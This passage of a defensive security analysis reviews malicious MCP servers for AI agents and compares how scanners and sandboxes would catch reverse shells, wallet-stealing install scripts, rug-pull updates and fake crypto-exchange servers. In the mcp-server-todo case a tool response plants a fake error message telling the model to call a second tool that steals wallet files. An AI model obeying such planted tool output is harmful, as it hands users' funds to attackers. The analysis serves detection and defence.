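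A sandbox run should easily catch all four servers. A system-call monitor would record a shell and an outgoing connection before the client sent any requests, and it would record the connection attempt even if the sandbox blocked it. The analyst would need to start recording before installing the npm server, because one of its two reverse shells opens during installation.

### Two servers confirmed through Connor

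Connor's marketplace run led to two confirmed cases. The first, mcp-pdftool-plus, offered "fast and secure" PDF reading, according to the package description on Socket's *mcp-pdftool-plus* page. When the model called the PDF-reading tool, the tool's code decoded and ran a hidden command that opened a reverse shell.

This server was also on PyPI and opened a reverse shell, but it isn't one of JFrog's three. It has a different name, its harmful code is in a tool instead of the start-up routine, and OSV's *MAL-2026-603* (2026) lists it under a separate campaign. OSV credits that record to Kamil Mańkowski. The record is dated January 29, 2026, about two months before the Connor paper, so mcp-server-todo may be the only one of the two that Connor's developers were first to report. PyPI has removed mcp-pdftool-plus, and the researchers asked the directory MCP.so to remove its listing.

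The second server, mcp-server-todo, posed as a to-do list service. The attack went like this:

1. The user asked to see their tasks, and the model called a tool named `list_todos`.
2. The tool's response contained a planted instruction. It claimed that there was a system error and told the model to call a second tool, `add_todo`, to diagnose it.
3. The model called `add_todo`.
4. The code behind `add_todo` searched the user's machine for cryptocurrency wallet files and sent their contents to the attacker.

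The attack needed both the text and the code. The planted text couldn't read a wallet file, and the code that could read one did nothing until the model called it. A user who only wanted to see their tasks would never have triggered the theft without the instruction in the response. (Huang, Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether an ordinary request to add a task also triggered it. If it did, the planted text mainly made the theft happen sooner.)

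Detecting the server is simpler than explaining the attack. The code of `add_todo` is enough to expose the server, because a to-do list has no use for wallet files. An analyst who saw only the planted text would find an odd instruction to call a to-do tool, but nothing that reveals a theft.

This fits the detectors' results, since only the metadata scanner mcp-scan, of the four, missed both servers. The PDF server's code contained no harmful description for it to detect, and in the laboratory test mcp-scan was also weak at detecting instructions planted in tool responses.

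Nobody has published system-call records for either server. A run of mcp-pdftool-plus should show the reverse shell as soon as the PDF tool receives a file it accepts. For mcp-server-todo, a simple client that calls every tool in turn would probably work better than a realistic agent, because it would call `add_todo` automatically, whereas a cautious model might ignore the planted instruction. The analyst would also need to leave a fake wallet file in the sandbox, or the record would show a search but no theft.

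### Copied projects, install scripts and disguised code

In February 2026, Straiker, another security company, reported a malicious copy of a server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker. The attackers had listed it in directories such as MCP Market. Straiker considers the list of contributors the clearest sign of fraud, because it included several fake accounts but not the original author. Code analysis and sandboxing don't cover that kind of evidence.

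The security company Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories from one operation, more than 800 of which posed as agent skills or MCP servers. The attackers copied real projects and added ZIP files containing malware. A scanner that examined only the copied code could find nothing wrong, and running that code might not open the ZIP file. Ordinary antivirus software that checks every downloaded file may be more useful here than a specialised MCP scanner.

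These repositories appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. That is about 0.5% of the 113,927 listings that MCPZoo collected, or roughly four times the share of malicious servers that Connor found. The comparison is loose because Island's figure includes skills as well as servers, but one active attacker can apparently change the base rate of malicious listings within a few months.

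In May 2026, one npm account published ten malicious packages in about two days. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-4208* (2026), they posed as MCP servers for cryptocurrency security and stole passwords and wallet keys at installation and whenever the model called a tool. OSV's *MAL-2026-4219* (2026) notes that version 1.0.1 of one package, wallet-security-checker, had no malicious installation script, while version 1.0.3 did.

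The metadata of wallet-security-checker was suspicious too, because its tools asked the user or the model for private keys. A metadata scanner could have warned about that before anyone handed over a key, but it couldn't have prevented the theft at installation. If the scanner had to install the server to read its metadata, that theft would already have happened.

In a case from August, version 1.57.1 of @kolbo/mcp contained malicious code that ran when the server made its first request to an online service, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-13938* (2026). The attacker had disguised the names of the functions the code used and the address it contacted, so simple pattern rules could miss both, although heavy disguise is itself a good reason to look closer. A sandbox run that only started the server and asked for its tool list would record nothing unusual. To trigger the code, the analyst would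 have to call a tool that contacts the service, though a made-up password might be enough because the code runs at the login step.

OSV also lists vulndify-mcp-server as malicious, but this label is more debatable. Its README mentions one harmless tool, while OSV's *MAL-2026-4774* (2026) reports two more in the code, one of which downloads and runs a program from any address the caller supplies. Comparing the README with the server's tool list would reveal the extra tools without code analysis. Hiding them makes malice more likely, but the download tool does harm only if someone gives it a harmful address, and the package's name suggests it could be a deliberately vulnerable demonstration.

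### The fake crypto-exchange servers

On November 26, 2026, the application-security company Apiiro reported two malicious servers on GitHub, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). The servers posed as helpers for Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. Users could supposedly ask an agent to check their trading volume, points and eligibility.

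The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes Apiiro's test of the attack on an isolated Windows machine. As soon as the agent started the server, a hidden background task began. The server installed the libraries it needed, and after about 18 seconds it downloaded an encrypted program and loaded it into memory. The malware included a program that stole data and another that watched the clipboard and replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' 23 addresses.

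These addresses had received about $49,900 by mid-November. That figure doesn't measure what the two servers stole, because the same operation had 36 repositories online when Apiiro reported it, including trading bots and wallet tools. The figure also counts money received rather than confirmed losses.

All of this happened before the agent called a tool, so a prompt asking the user to approve each call would have come too late. A model better at resisting planted instructions wouldn't have helped either, because the attack didn't use any.

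The operation's repositories also showed false signs of popularity. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on them, and 1,222 looked as if someone had created them in batches. A bot had made nearly all the recorded code changes. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make.

A metadata scan would probably have found nothing wrong with tools that check a user's points. If the scan launched the server to get the tool list, it would also have started the malware.

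Scanners that watch npm and PyPI missed these servers because the attackers distributed them only through GitHub. Source analysis of the downloaded repository could have found the hidden task in the start-up code. It would have shown that the server downloads and runs a program, but not what that program does. ThreatRoundup also recommends treating large binary files in a Python project as a warning sign. Apiiro has published detection rules for the source code and for the behaviour of infected machines. These should help find other copies from this operation, but malicious servers with different code may not trigger them.

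Apiiro's test confirms that a sandbox run can expose the attack if it uses the right operating system and lasts long enough. A Linux container might record the download but probably not the Windows malware that follows. Even on Windows, a test as short as SandScope's three-second shallow scans could end before the download, which came 18 seconds into the first start and about seven seconds into a later one.

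### Replies to the rug pull

postmark-mcp, @lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server and wallet-security-checker all had a harmless version before the malicious one. Developers and researchers have proposed several defences against such changes.

The simplest precaution is to pin the version, which means configuring the host to keep using the exact release that someone has checked. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would never have run the malicious update. Pinning doesn't help someone who first installs the server after it has become malicious, and it blocks security fixes. It also doesn't control what a server downloads while running. A user who cloned one of the fake exchange servers had a fixed copy of its code, but the attackers could presumably have changed the program it downloaded at any time.

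Hashing tool definitions misses code changes that leave the description unchanged, which is apparently what happened with postmark-mcp. In the other two rug pulls, the reported changes were also in code or installation scripts. A hash of the whole package would catch all of these changes, but it would also raise an alert for every legitimate update. Schipper's registry alone has thousands of releases a day, and someone would still have to find the few malicious ones.

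Bhatt and colleagues proposed signing tool definitions in 2025 with ETDI (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface). Huang, Zhao and colleagues describe ETDI as adding cryptographic proof of identity, tool definitions that are fixed for each version, and explicit permissions to MCP. Proof of identity could have stopped postmark-mcp from passing as Postmark's own server if the host had checked for Postmark's signature.

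A signature shows who published something, but a malicious author can sign a malicious server. A signature on a tool's definition also doesn't cover the code behind it, so the signature remains valid if that code changes. Explicit permissions would have done little against postmark-mcp, which needed permission to send emails in both its benign and its malicious versions.

A directory that rescans each new version may catch harmful updates. Comparing the new code with the last approved version would have made the theft in postmark-mcp very easy to spot. But users may install an update before the scanner reaches it. The installation script appeared in wallet-security-checker about two days after a version without it, so a weekly scan could have come too late. Outsiders can rescan a hosted server's tool list but not its code.

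Koi recommends continuous monitoring, and sells a product that checks packages before they reach a company's machines and flags suspicious updates. Monitoring after installation may come too late, since the fake exchange servers loaded their malware in seconds. A monitor would have had to read the contents of postmark-mcp's requests to notice the extra recipient.

Restricting a server to a list of permitted network addresses would have blocked the reverse shells and probably the malware download. It wouldn't have stopped the email theft, because the stolen emails went through Postmark, which the server needed to reach to work at all.

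### The cases side by side

In this table, "observed" means somebody has reported the evidence from the server itself, and "inferred" means the evidence follows from how the attack worked.

| Case | Where the harm sat | Metadata scan | Source analysis | Sandbox run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Tool code, after an update | Nothing (inferred) | Extra email recipient (observed) | Extra recipient, if the test reads the request (inferred) |
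| The four run-command servers | Start-up code, plus an install script in one | Risky capability only (inferred) | Reverse shell (observed) | Reverse shell before any tool call (inferred) |
| mcp-pdftool-plus | Tool code | Nothing (observed) | Flagged by two scanners (observed) | Reverse shell when the tool runs (inferred) |
| mcp-server-todo | Tool response and a second tool's code | Nothing (observed) | Flagged by two scanners (observed) | Search for wallet files (inferred) |
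| wallet-security-checker | Install script, tool code and metadata | Requests for private keys (inferred) | Theft at installation (observed) | Theft at installation and during calls (inferred) |
| @kolbo/mcp | Disguised code at the login step | Nothing (inferred) | Disguised code (observed) | Malicious code, after a suitable call (inferred) |
| Fake Lighter and Aster servers | Start-up code | Nothing (inferred) | Hidden task and download (observed) | Malware installation on Windows (observed) |

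Source analysis has the best results in the table, but it would not necessarily catch every malicious server. Most of the entries show only that an analyst who already knew about the attack could point to it in the code, which is much easier than finding it among thousands of benign servers. The published scanner results cover only two of the cases, and a scanner that catches only 22% of malicious servers would still catch both about one time in 20.

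The cases also aren't a random sample. The four run-command servers came from one campaign, and the table can include only attacks that have been discovered. All the servers in the table ran on the user's machine, where researchers could obtain the code. A hosted server that quietly kept its users' data would be much harder to discover, so not having such a case in the table is only weak evidence that none exist.
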